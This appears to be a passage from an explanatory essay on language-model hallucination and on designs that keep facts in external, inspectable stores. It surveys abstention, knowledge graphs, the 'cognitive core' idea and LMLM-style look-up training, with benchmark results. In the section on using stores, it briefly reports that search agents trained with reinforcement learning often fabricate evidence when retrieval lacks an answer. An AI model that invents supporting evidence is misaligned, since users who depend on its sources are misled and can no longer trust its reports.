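A stricter reward would not necessarily remove the remaining errors, either. Models taking AA-Omniscience are told to abstain when they aren't confident, and Fable 5.2 still gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Some of these answers may be guesses that a stated penalty would discourage. Others may be errors that look the same as knowledge in the network's internal signals, such as misconceptions learned from the training text or the false claims that Guo and Li expect will score as high as facts. A model that is 95% sure of a false date will still give it if the threshold for answering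 is 90%.

Even perfect abstention would leave the user without an answer. If Fable 5.2 replaced every wrong answer with "I don't know", it would still fail to answer 21% of the questions fully, and Carbon would fail on 42%. If ChatGPT had told the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* that it knew of no suitable precedent, they would not have filed invented ones, but they would still have had to find real cases elsewhere. Abstention can remove falsehoods, but the missing facts have to come from more training or from a source outside the weights.

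### Long answers

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test models on one fact at a time, while people often ask for a biography, a report or a legal brief. Kalai and colleagues include such requests in their framework by treating a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they add that it would be natural to consider the number of errors.

A confidence threshold has very different effects depending on whether a model applies it to a whole response or to each claim. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. For the whole biography to pass a 75% threshold, each claim would need a probability of about 98.6%, so a model that applied the threshold to whole responses would decline to write most biographies. If it applied a 90% threshold to each claim, it would keep all 20, and the biography would contain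 one falsehood on average.

Besides answering or abstaining, a model can leave out doubtful claims, mark them as uncertain or make them less specific. If asked for Kalai's birthday, it could say "sometime in autumn", which is true and still tells the user something. This fits Kalai and colleagues' notion of behavioural calibration, under which a model should give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least t.

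But "most useful" is hard to score. If a benchmark penalises errors but not omissions, a one-sentence biography is the safest answer. If it also requires particular details, guessing at them can again raise the model's score. Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which models draft legal documents, combines a list of requirements with a check for invented material. In version 1.1, according to Artificial Analysis, a document that meets every requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Graders can check for this by comparing each document with source files supplied for the task. A biography written from the model's weights has no source files, so a grader has to find evidence for each claim separately.

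Omission also hides the gap from the reader. Someone who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but a biography that leaves out a person's doctorate looks the same whether the person never earned one or the model was uncertain. The model would have to mark what it left out for the omission to be useful, and a high score on single questions doesn't establish that it can do this across several pages.

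## The argument for keeping reasoning and memory apart

A model that abstains when unsure still can't supply the missing fact, and it can't show where the facts it does supply came from. Some researchers conclude that a network's weights are the wrong place to keep facts. Their argument rests on four premises about weights and a fifth, about the alternative, that often goes unstated:

1. Weights hold facts in compressed form, mixed with one another and with skills such as grammar and arithmetic.
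2. A fact in the weights carries no record of its source.
3. Nobody can reliably correct or delete one fact in the weights without affecting others.
4. No signal inside the network reliably separates a recalled fact from an invented one.
5. A store outside the weights can avoid these problems, and a model can use it without bringing them back.

Therefore, facts belong in a store that persists, that people can inspect, and that reports when an entry is missing.

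Research on capacity and on the known-entity circuit supports much of what the premises claim about compression and unreliable signals. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) adds a reason to expect trouble with correcting facts. A database uses the same record to answer every query about a fact. In the models studied, however, a fact learned on one task often failed to appear on others during training, and different tasks used different sets of parameters for the same fact. Correcting a fact for one kind of question might therefore leave the old version in place for another.

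### What "persistent" and "verifiable" require

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, give a recent and fairly exact account of what such a store should contain. They write one unit of knowledge as

κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ)

Here c is the content and f is its form, such as text or a table row. C is the set of conditions under which the content holds, π is its provenance (where it came from), and ρ is its status, which includes its version, the level of confidence in it, and whether it is an observation, an inference or a guess. Even a simple fact, such as someone's employer, needs conditions in the form of dates, because people change jobs.

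A persistent store has to outlast both the conversation and the model, and its entries should change only when someone edits them. Text in a prompt doesn't last, because the software discards it when the session ends. Weights last longer, but further training can alter the facts in them, and a company that replaces its model can't move those facts into the new one.

To verify an entry, a person or program must be able to read it, trace it to its source and test it against other evidence. A verifiable entry may still be false, but a reader has some way to find out. Verifying an answer also requires a link from the answer to the entry. Gao and colleagues exclude stores of numerical vectors and small sets of add-on weights made from documents because nobody can read, cite or revise these directly, even if a developer can update them.

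A separate memory also needs a way to report that an entry is missing. A database searched by exact name can return nothing, but a search engine that ranks passages by similarity always has a closest match, so it needs a further test to tell a passage that answers the question from one that is only similar. An empty result shows only that this particular store lacks the fact, since a court decision missing from one database may be in another.

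### Dietterich's modular design

Thomas Dietterich (2024), a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, argued for this separation in his slides *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*. He said that language models are statistical models of knowledge bases, but people want the knowledge base itself. His example was a table of four executives, three of whom work in California and one in Oregon. If a user asks where Karen Lynch works, the database returns "Unknown" because it has no row for her. A statistical model of the same table returns California with a probability of 75% and Oregon with 25%. The correct answer is Rhode Island, which is not in the table.

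Neither system has the fact, but the statistical model produces something that looks like an answer. Post-training can teach a language model to decline such questions, so the example shows default behavior rather than a limit on what language models can do.

Dietterich's alternative divides the work of a language model among separate components:

- A language component interprets what the user writes and produces the replies.
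- Factual and common-sense knowledge sit in their own stores.
- A situation model keeps track of the current conversation, including what each side has asserted and is trying to achieve.
- Episodic memory records past events.
- Planning and formal reasoning have their own components, and a further one monitors and coordinates the rest.

At each turn, the system updates the situation model, extends its plan for the conversation, fetches relevant facts and writes a reply. The facts form a knowledge graph, a network of things joined by labelled links. One link connects KTNV-TV, a television station in Las Vegas, to its owner, the E. W. Scripps Company. If the station were sold, someone could change that link without changing the rest of the graph. Dietterich wants developers to train the language component together with the graph, so that the component learns to send queries and updates.

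Dietterich expects this design to be consistent and easy to update, to support attribution, and to produce "no hallucinations". The design alone doesn't guarantee the absence of hallucinations, because the language component still writes the sentence and could add something the graph never returned. He also says that general rules and continuing processes, such as a battery running down, fit poorly into a graph. In Oregon State University's seminar announcement, *What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead*, he hoped a modular design would address all the shortcomings of language models. He is more cautious in his slides, which leave planning failures and non-linguistic knowledge unaddressed.

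The nearest precedent Dietterich cites is NELL, a program that ran from 2010 to 2018. It extracted facts as links of this kind, collected evidence for and against each one, and inferred new relationships. He thinks it is time to build another NELL using language models. His slides describe a research programme, and he ends by acknowledging that many details remain to be worked out.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

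Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, would go further and take most of the facts out of the network. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he argued that pretraining does two unrelated things: it fills a model with knowledge, and it builds the internal algorithms that make the model intelligent. He wants to keep the algorithms and remove much of the knowledge, leaving what he calls a "cognitive core".

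He compares knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago and text in the prompt to working memory. He told Patel that a model describing a book from its weights will often be roughly right, but does much better with the full chapter in its prompt.

Karpathy guesses that a core with a billion parameters could be very good. It would reason well, recognise when it lacked a fact, and look the fact up. Current models can only partly recognise when they lack a fact, because the signal they rely on responds more to familiar names than to stored facts. A core might need this ability less, because a model that looks up almost everything has to judge its own recall less often.

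Most developers couldn't train such a core directly from web text. In a July 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He expected models to grow before they could shrink, because large models would have to help rewrite the data into a better form. He told Patel that developers would probably distil the core from a larger model, which means training the core to reproduce the larger model's probabilities.

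Small models have already improved a great deal. Goedecke notes in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, scored around 44% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem-solving, while a 3-billion-parameter Gemma model scores around 65%. He also says a small reasoning core is appealing because it would avoid unnecessary computation. When someone asks a large model which email in their inbox matters most, the model computes with weights that encode irrelevant facts, such as who the kings of England were.

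*HRM-Text* (2026) reports a compact model that does well on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, without the broad memorisation of facts typical of much larger training runs. Its developers propose connecting a model like this to a separate store of facts, but they haven't built the combined system. Mathematics is also a favourable test, because the problems usually include the facts needed to solve them.

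Karpathy would keep some basic knowledge in the model because, as he told Patel, you "can't think in your head" if you have to look everything up. A billion parameters would have room for it. At 2 bits per parameter, they could hold about 250 million simple facts if they were used for nothing else.

### How *A Definition of AGI* treats memory

A proposed measure of general intelligence offers some support for a separate memory, but less than its wording suggests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10%, and two of them concern long-term memory.

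Storage is the ability to keep learning from recent experience, such as remembering a day later the name of someone the user introduced. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10 on it. Retrieval is the ability to access what a system has already stored, with six points for fluency and four for avoiding hallucinations. Both models got four points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations. One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and a good answer would be that he never fought one there.

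Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat hallucination as imprecise recall from a system's own memory. They describe looking up facts with a search tool as a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides the model's unreliable access to facts in its weights and its lack of a persistent store that it can update with private interactions and changing circumstances.

This supports the complaint that the models of the time had no persistent memory, but not the argument for keeping facts outside the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might be an add-on module that continually adjusts the weights. Such a memory could persist without being verifiable, and Gao and colleagues reject this kind of store because nobody can read it.

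The essay *A bad definition of AGI* questions the word "contortion". It argues that if search is a workaround, so is written reasoning, which uses a model's strength in language to make up for weakness in logic. It also objects that a test which switches parts off would fail an imagined AI made of four parts that are stupid alone but intelligent together. This is a fair criticism of the scoring. Someone who needs the right date has no reason to care whether it came from the weights or a database, though they may care a great deal whether they can check it.

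### Reasoning without the facts

Goedecke doubts the cognitive core mainly because reasoning may depend on broad knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples and only later apply it generally. If models do the same, removing the examples could remove the technique. He adds that larger models seem to form broader abstractions, such as "animal" as well as "dog", and that a small core may have no room for them.

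Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, goes further in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, predicting that the core hypothesis is wrong because knowledge is integral to thinking. He thinks a version of himself with equal intelligence but much less knowledge would be "kind of dumb" in practice. He accepts a "Minimum Viable Knowledge Base" for many tasks, but only because carrying extra information requires more computation.

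Karpathy believes knowledge can also hinder a model. While writing nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT, he built his own version of a standard component, and coding models kept trying to put the standard one back. Mowshowitz has seen models make the same kind of mistake, but blames their inability to accept a correction rather than their knowledge of the usual method.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's memorised text from its more general abilities. They used curvature, a measure of how sharply the training penalty bends as the weights move in a given direction. Averaged over a large sample of texts, curvature is high for weights that help with many of them and near zero for weights that serve one memorised passage, because those weights matter only for that passage. They split the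 weights in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, into components, kept those with the highest curvature, and removed the rest.

| Task | Share of original accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from the weights | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

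Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It barely changed for the largest city in a country but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

The result supports Karpathy on logic and on reading, which a model must do well to use a separate memory. It counts against the idea that facts and skills are thoroughly mixed, except for arithmetic, which seems to share the narrow, specialised weights that facts use. But the edited model still answered most of the factual questions it had answered before, so it was far from a fact-free core. It had also learned to reason by training on ordinary text, full of facts, before the edit, so Goedecke could still be right that a model needs the examples while it is learning.

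The finding also eases a tension in the case for separation. If facts and skills were completely mixed, removing the facts would damage reasoning, as critics fear, but if they were cleanly separated, developers might be able to correct facts in place and would have less need of a store. Merullo and colleagues could suppress memorised material in bulk, but that does not mean developers can correct a single birthday.

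### Using the store and trusting it

A model also needs knowledge to decide what to look up and to judge what it finds. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tested how much models benefit from familiar facts when documents are available. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and used a language model to write more than 6,000 documents about them, in two versions. One version uses real names. The other has the same sentences but consistently replaces the names, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

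One question asks whom the city where Ryan Reynolds was born is named after. In the invented world, it asks the same thing about Derek Veylan. Both questions need two look-ups and the same reasoning, so the benefit of familiarity is

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Without documents, a model scores poorly on the invented names, and the gap between its scores with real and invented names reflects what it has memorised. If it relied entirely on the documents once it had them, the gap should fall to zero. Gu and colleagues found that retrieval raised scores in both worlds and sometimes narrowed the gap, but never closed it. The same was true when models had to follow links from page to page.

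This supports the critics, but some of the advantage may come from questions where retrieval failed and the model answered from its weights, rather than from better searching or judgment. The models also kept their general knowledge of what cities and universities are, which Karpathy would presumably leave in the core. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides similar evidence. It gave 11 models the same search tools and questions designed to limit the use of memorised knowledge, and the models scored lower and ranked differently than on older tests. This comparison is less controlled than the one in *SynthWorlds* because the questions themselves were different.

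A model can still answer wrongly when it knows the right facts and the search also returns them. The benchmark *IRB* (2026) includes a category of questions that a model answers correctly without search and for which the search returns correct text. No model correctly answered all the questions in this category that had no false premises.

A model can still make up an answer when its memory store reports that a fact is missing. According to *SOAR* (2026), search agents trained with reinforcement learning often fabricate evidence when the text they have retrieved doesn't contain the answer. Some designs make guessing the fallback. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) keeps changeable facts in an external store that developers can write to, and the system uses a stored answer only if a gate accepts it. Otherwise the network predicts the answer alone, the same process that leads models without a store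 to make up birthdays. To keep the benefit of "Unknown", a system would have to decline to answer at that point or search another source.

The store itself can be wrong. Dietterich acknowledges that using a single knowledge graph means assuming one coherent, true account of the world, whereas people disagree, evidence can be inconclusive, and cultures differ. He suggests attaching an argument from evidence to each assertion, or building several small worlds that are each consistent. Systems would also have to judge which sources to trust, which he compares to the long contest between search engines and spammers. An attacker who plants one false entry could cause errors in every model that reads the store, although correcting that entry would fix the error for all of them.

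Maintaining the entries is expensive. Gao and colleagues note that Cyc, a knowledge base written by hand, took large investments and remained incomplete, and that Wikidata depends on continuing work by volunteers and other curators. They expect language models to take over much of the fact-finding. That would lower the cost, but a model that writes entries can put its hallucinations into the store, where they may look more authoritative than they did in a chat. Gao and colleagues want to prevent this by using the status field to mark a model's prediction as a judgement instead of an observed fact. This works only if whoever writes the entry fills in the field correctly.

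### Recall and reasoning inside one model

Separating recall from reasoning doesn't necessarily require two components. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, trained single networks to label the two kinds of step while keeping the facts in the weights. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step solutions to questions, tagged each step as memory or reasoning, and turned the memory steps into factual questions, which it then answered separately. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the results, with special markers before each step.

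Jin and colleagues report that the markers improved Llama-3.1-8B's scores on two tests. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 82.3% when trained with markers and 78.3% when trained on the same steps without them. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 86.6% with markers and 82.6% without. With markers assigned at random, it scored 79.5% and 84.0%, so most of the gain came from putting the right label on each step.

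GPT-4o then classified every remaining error. The last column below shows how many more questions per 100 the model would answer correctly if every error attributed to memory disappeared, which is a simple upper limit on the gain from better memory.

| Test | Accuracy | Errors blamed on reasoning | Errors blamed on memory | Possible gain from perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 78.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.4 points |
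| CommonsenseQA | 82.3% | 78.4% | 21.6% | 3.8 points |
| TruthfulQA | 86.6% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 2.8 points |

Going by these figures, even a perfect memory store would prevent few of this model's errors. But the tests cover fairly common knowledge, such as whether mixed martial arts came entirely from the Roman Colosseum. On a test of birthdays or case citations, memory would presumably be the cause of errors far more often.

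The two kinds of error are also hard to tell apart. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure. The right answer is a bank, but the model recalled that department stores and malls often have revolving doors and chose the department store. Jin and colleagues count this as faulty reasoning from correct knowledge. It could equally be a missing fact, since nothing the model recalled mentioned banks. In a check of the labels, GPT-4o-mini agreed with 89–94% of those for memory steps but only 71–78% of those for reasoning steps, so some steps labelled as reasoning may have contained recalled facts. The TruthfulQA percentages are also based on only about 22 errors, judging by the size of the test set.

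Jin and colleagues acknowledge that complex chains of reasoning may not divide neatly into recall and reasoning. In one such case, reported by Gekhman and colleagues, Gemini recalled a king of Nepal only after listing the earlier ones. A system with a separate store would have to query it repeatedly to alternate between recall and reasoning in this way.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

Proponents of a separate memory may be making the strong claim that a system can't be factually dependable without one, or the weak claim that it can, but that reaching the same standard is harder or more expensive.

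The strong claim is mistaken if "dependable" means only that a system avoids false statements. The database-and-calculator example shows that a system can eliminate errors by declining to answer often enough. If the system must also answer most questions, compression supports the weak claim. The storage theorems show that storing many unrelated facts requires a large network, which is expensive but possible.

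The difficulty of correcting single facts also supports only the weak claim, because a developer can always retrain the model. It supports a stronger claim if the weights no longer change, because the model then can't know the result of an election held after training unless someone supplies it from outside. However, a prompt would be enough to supply the result, and a prompt doesn't have to persist.

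Whether the unreliable signal for recall supports the strong claim depends on why the signal is unreliable. If the cause is training that rewards guessing, better training should help, and the falling error rates on AA-Omniscience suggest that it does. Guo and Li prove that some false claims will score exactly as high as facts, which comes closer to showing that a reliable signal is impossible. But their proof applies to models that make the best use of limited space, and the share of these false claims shrinks as the space per fact grows.

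The lack of a record of sources is the best support for the strong claim, if "dependable" includes being open to checking. A model can produce a citation from its weights, but the citation is one more arbitrary fact, and only something outside the model can confirm it. The person checking therefore needs an external record. This doesn't mean the model must consult the record while answering, since someone can check the answer afterwards, as Deloitte could have done with its citations.

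The weak claim is about cost, so settling it requires comparing systems. Gao and colleagues propose a demanding test: an organised store of knowledge has to outperform agents that work directly from the raw records. If the agents did as well, facts might still belong outside the weights, but ordinary documents could hold them without a knowledge graph.

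## Language models trained to look facts up

One way to test whether facts belong outside the weights is to train the same network twice on the same text, once with a database and once without. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Their Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM) learns during pretraining to query a database for facts about particular people, places and things. This is meant to keep most of those facts out of its weights, where they would remain if retrieval were added only after pretraining.

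### From a sentence to a database call

Each fact in the database consists of an entity, a relation and a value. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the entity is Napoleon, the relation is his birth date and the value is the date itself. Before training, an annotating model writes a look-up call into the sentence just before the value:

Napoleon was born on (Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

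The contents of the call also become a record in the database.

Zhao and colleagues needed such calls throughout about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, so they had GPT-4o annotate a small sample and trained a cheaper model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do the rest. GPT-4o could read ahead in a passage, and some of its calls seem to have depended on details the text had not yet mentioned. A model that writes from left to right could not learn to produce those calls. To filter them out, they briefly trained another copy of Llama on the sample and discarded the 10% of calls it predicted worst. The finished database has 54.6 million records about 9.5 million entities.

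The LMLM then trains on the annotated text by predicting the next token, as usual, but with no penalty for the value that the database returns:

L = −Σ m(t) log p(t), summing over every token t

Here p(t) is the probability the model assigned to token t given all the tokens before it. The factor m(t) masks the returned value and the marker that closes the call, meaning it is 0 for those tokens and 1 for all others.

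Without the mask, training would push the model to predict "August 15, 1769" right after "Birth Date", which it could do only by memorising the date. With the mask, the model still has to predict the date when it appears again in the sentence, but by then it can use attention to copy the first occurrence. When Zhao and colleagues tested this on invented facts, the penalty on the returned values fell quickly in ordinary training but stayed high when they masked those values, which suggests that the masked model was not memorising them.

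When someone asks the trained model when Napoleon was born, the process runs as follows:

1. The model writes "Napoleon was born on", opens a call and fills in "Napoleon" and "Birth Date".
2. Software pauses the model, turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares that list with the ones for the stored records.
3. If the closest record has a similarity of at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, the software inserts its value. Otherwise it inserts the word "unknown".
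4. The model copies the date into its sentence and continues.

Because the software matches by similarity, a query for Napoleon's "Birthday" can still find the record for his "Birth Date".

### What the database added

The largest LMLM has 382 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues used three tests of factual accuracy to compare it with a standard model of the same size, trained on the same text without look-up calls. For FActScore, a model writes 100 short biographies, and the score is the percentage of individual claims in them that a trusted source supports. T-REx has 11,615 factual sentences to complete, such as one saying that Jaideep Sahni is an Indian actor. The version of PopQA they used has 1,399 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month.

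| Test | Standard model | LMLM | LMLM with the database switched off | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 | 34.0 |
| T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 | 60.5 |
| PopQA | 22.7 | 50.8 | – | 29.2 |

The gain was largest on PopQA, as one would expect if small networks are worst at storing obscure facts. The LMLM also easily beat Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger, on that test. Zhao and colleagues write that their model "matches" the factual precision of Llama 2 7B, but the LMLM scored slightly lower on the other two tests.

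With its database switched off, the LMLM scored below the standard model on both tests that were repeated. The gains therefore came from the database, and the LMLM's weights evidently held fewer facts than the standard model's. The LMLM still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences without look-ups, so its weights held some facts or it could guess from context.

The evidence that the model kept its other abilities is weaker. On five tests of language and common sense, the LMLM averaged 37.8% and the standard model 37.7%, but random guessing would have scored 30.7%. Models this weak had little reasoning ability to lose, so the experiment barely tests whether reasoning depends on knowing facts.

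Zhao and colleagues also compared the LMLM with ordinary retrieval, using models of about 355 million parameters. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the four most relevant Wikipedia passages before it answered. The LMLM did better on FActScore (23.9 against 20.1) and PopQA (52.0 against 37.5), but GPT-2 with retrieval did much better on T-REx (75.8 against 58.7). Many T-REx sentences come from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia often finds the sentence with the blank already filled in. GPT-2 was also trained on different text and was not trained to use retrieved passages. A fairer comparison would have given the same passages to the standard model trained on Wikipedia.

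Annotating the text to build the database took about 1.5 times as much computation as training the standard model, and the added calls made training itself take 1.7 times as much. The total was 3.2 times the computation used for the standard model, although later models can reuse the annotations. Generating each token also took 2.2 times as long. The researchers matched the two models on size and text but not on total computation, so a larger standard model trained with the same total might have closed some of the gap. It probably would not have done so on obscure subjects, where even Llama 2 7B was far behind.

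### Why most of the claims were still unsupported

A FActScore of 31.9 means that about two thirds of the claims in the LMLM's biographies had no support. Each biography contained about 34 claims, of which about 11 were supported, compared with about 5 of 32 for the standard model. The database roughly doubled the number of supported claims but reduced unsupported ones only from about 27 to 23 per biography.

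The LMLM begins its biography of Ko Itakura, a Japanese footballer, by looking up his position, team, birthplace and date of birth and copying the results. It then states, without any look-up, that he played baseball as a child and took up football after watching an exhibition match. The database can't correct claims like these because the model never looks them up.

Other claims followed look-ups in which the similarity search returned a record about the right person but the wrong relation, and the model guessed the answer from its weights. When the model looked up the year Itakura joined his club, the database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model wrote "2013". When it looked up which manager had made him a regular player, the database returned "Japan national team" and the model wrote "Shinji Ono".

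When Zhao and colleagues made the search stricter, forcing the model to choose only queries that exactly matched an existing record, its FActScore fell to 23.5. They think the database was too small for this method.

The model also was not trained to handle failed look-ups. After an "unknown" in a biography, it carries on writing, and in the T-REx test it completes the sentence from its weights. Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 T-REx look-ups by hand and found that 64% matched the right record exactly. In 10% the record was missing, in 18% the sentence gave too little context for a good query, and the rest had ambiguous or multiple matches.

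An unsupported claim may be true, since the trusted source may omit a true detail and the ChatGPT-based checker can make mistakes. The LMLM is also a base model, without the post-training that teaches chatbots to abstain. Zhao and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to teach it to check results and backtrack when the database lacks a fact, so this design might be able to score above 31.9.

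The calls do make errors easier to trace. A reader who sees "2013" next to a record containing only a club's name can tell that the year has no source.

### Deleting and changing facts

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to use look-up calls, put the fictional authors' details in a database, and deleted the records for 5% of the data. They then tested statistically whether the model behaved differently from one that had never trained on the deleted material. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference.

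The model with a database passed the deletion test with a p-value of 0.31, and deletion did not reduce its performance on the remaining material. The best competing method, which retrains the weights to suppress chosen facts, also passed, with a p-value of 0.14, but it scored lower on a measure of general usefulness. Its score was 0.45, compared with 0.55 for the model with a database and 0.60 for a model trained without the deleted material. The first two scores are not strictly comparable, because look-up calls change how the measure works. The 382-million-parameter LMLM also passed the deletion test.

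This supports the claim that a store makes single facts easier to remove, but the conditions were favourable. GPT-4o had annotated every question and answer, so the researchers could assume all the facts were in the database. In ordinary text, an annotator will miss some mentions of a fact, and the model will train on those mentions in the usual way.

Someone deleting a fact also has to find every record of it. The Wikipedia database contains 8.5 million different relation names, nearly as many as it has entities, so the same fact may be stored under several names. The two published biographies of Itakura, for instance, contain separate look-ups for his "Team" and his "Current Team".

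In a test of changed facts, the LMLM correctly answered 69.6% of 1,000 questions that required a chain of look-ups through edited records. The best earlier method scored 61.8% with a much larger model. Zhao and colleagues used the benchmark's own database, which contained all the necessary facts. The LMLM still failed on about 30% of the questions, so a complete and correct database does not guarantee correct answers.

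### Which facts fit into records

Three-part records suit facts with one short answer, such as a birth date, a birthplace or a thesis supervisor. They can't hold the conditions, source and level of confidence that Gao and colleagues want stored with each fact, so a record of a footballer's current team becomes false when the player moves. An explanation of why a battle was lost doesn't fit into a record, because it connects many events and is open to dispute.

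In *Memory³*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give a more formal account of which knowledge can be moved out of a model's weights. They divide what a model has learned into specific and abstract knowledge. Specific knowledge produces nearly the same output every time, as when "China" and "capital" lead to "Beijing". Abstract knowledge is a procedure whose output varies with its input, such as multiplying two numbers or copying a name from earlier in the text.

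Yang and colleagues call a piece of knowledge separable if a model that lacks it can compensate by reading. Without help, the model gives at least one token of the answer a probability of 50% or less. With a suitable text in its prompt, it gives every token at least 90%. They argue, in an informal proof, that all specific knowledge is separable, because a model that can find and copy text can take the answer from an example. They have no such argument for abstract knowledge, although they think some of it may be separable too. A table of products, for instance, can supply the answer to 123 × 456 but can't replace the ability to multiply.

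Being able to move a fact out of the weights doesn't mean that doing so is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues propose storing each fact in whichever form minimises

cost of writing + n × cost of reading

where n is how often the model will use the fact. Training a fact into the weights costs a lot once, while fetching it from a store costs a little every time. By their estimate for a model with 2.4 billion parameters, facts that the model will use more than about 13,400 times belong in the weights. This calculation covers only computation, so a developer might still put a common fact in a store to make it easier to check.

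Zhao and colleagues measured how much each group of facts contributes to accuracy. For each fact, they compared how well a standard model and an LMLM predicted the text after brief training. They then trained models with 176 million parameters, moving the facts that were hardest for the standard model into the database first. One hard fact was who supervised the astronomer Elsa van Dien's thesis. An easy one was that Kagoshima District, Kagoshima, is in Kagoshima Prefecture, which is clear from the name.

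| Share of facts in the database | FActScore |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.1 |
| 25% | 17.2 |
| 50% | 26.1 |
| 75% | 27.1 |
| 90% | 29.2 |
| 100% | 30.6 |

Moving the harder half of the facts out of the weights accounted for 78% of the improvement. Moving the easier half helped only a little, so a developer who wanted fewer look-ups could leave many common facts in the weights and lose a little accuracy.

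### Storing free text instead

A follow-up, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), relaxes the format. It stores short stretches of text copied word for word from the source, so the annotator can't invent a value, and links each entry to its source document. The model marks where a fact is missing instead of writing a query. Software then takes the list of numbers at the marker's position in the network's last layer, finds the stored entry with the most similar list, and inserts its text. Training pushes each such list towards the one for a question that the fact answers and away from the lists for other questions.

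Feldman and colleagues' best model, which has 360 million parameters and a database of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified. It scored 0.5 with the database switched off, and a standard model trained on the same text scored 1.3. Feldman and colleagues point out that 21.7 is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the public leaderboard. That difference reflects the database more than the network, since the leaderboard tests what models can recall without a database.

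Biographies improved less. The version trained only on Wikipedia had a FActScore of 34.2, so about two thirds of its claims were still unsupported. Feldman and colleagues compare this with 22.9 for an LMLM they rebuilt on the same architecture. Zhao and colleagues' original LMLM, of about the same size, scored 31.9, so the advantage over the earlier design may be closer to 2 points than 11. The database accounts for only part of the gain over a standard model, which scored 10.0, since the new model still scored 18.7 with look-ups disabled.

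Most of the model's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. Fewer came from failing to look anything up, and the model rarely misused a correct entry. Forcing a look-up before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model was also poor at judging when it needed one. The design makes wrong entries harder to diagnose, because people can read the retrieved text but not the query that fetched it. In the procedure Feldman and colleagues describe, the software also takes the closest entry however weak the match, so the model never gets an "unknown" result.

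Both projects build the database from the training text. *KARLA* (2026) covers the case where an organisation already has a database and wants a model to answer from it. It generates the training examples from that database.

### Memories that people cannot read or edit

Many other designs add a memory to a language model, but a separate memory is not necessarily one that people can check. In a 2020 design called kNN-LM, the memory has an entry for every position in a body of text, consisting of the network's internal numbers at that position and the token that came next. As Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *MLP Memory*, the software finds the entries most similar to the current position and blends their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

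p = λ × p(from the memory) + (1 − λ) × p(from the model)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. A memory of about 100 million tokens takes up nearly 500 gigabytes, even for a small GPT-2 model. A person can read each stored token, but a single token seldom states a fact. RETRO, from 2022, instead fetches whole passages every 64 tokens and feeds them into the network through extra attention layers. People can read and replace those passages, but the network also learns facts from its training text, so deleting a passage doesn't remove the fact from the weights.

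Yang and colleagues' model, Memory³, converts 110 million short passages into the numbers that attention would compute from them, and loads five of these memories for every 64 tokens. People can't read the numbers, but they can read the passage that each memory came from. Introducing the memories at the start of pretraining made no difference, possibly because the network was still too weak to use them and learned to ignore them. The researchers therefore trained the final version on 3.1 trillion tokens without memories and only about 120 billion with them, so it had ample opportunity to learn facts in its weights first.

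Memory³ averaged 48.6 on a set of hallucination tests, ahead of 41.0 for the best of the other models. Yang and colleagues did not repeat these tests with the memories switched off, so the lead could come from differences in training. They did make that comparison on tests of general ability, where the memories raised the average from 60.8 to 63.3.

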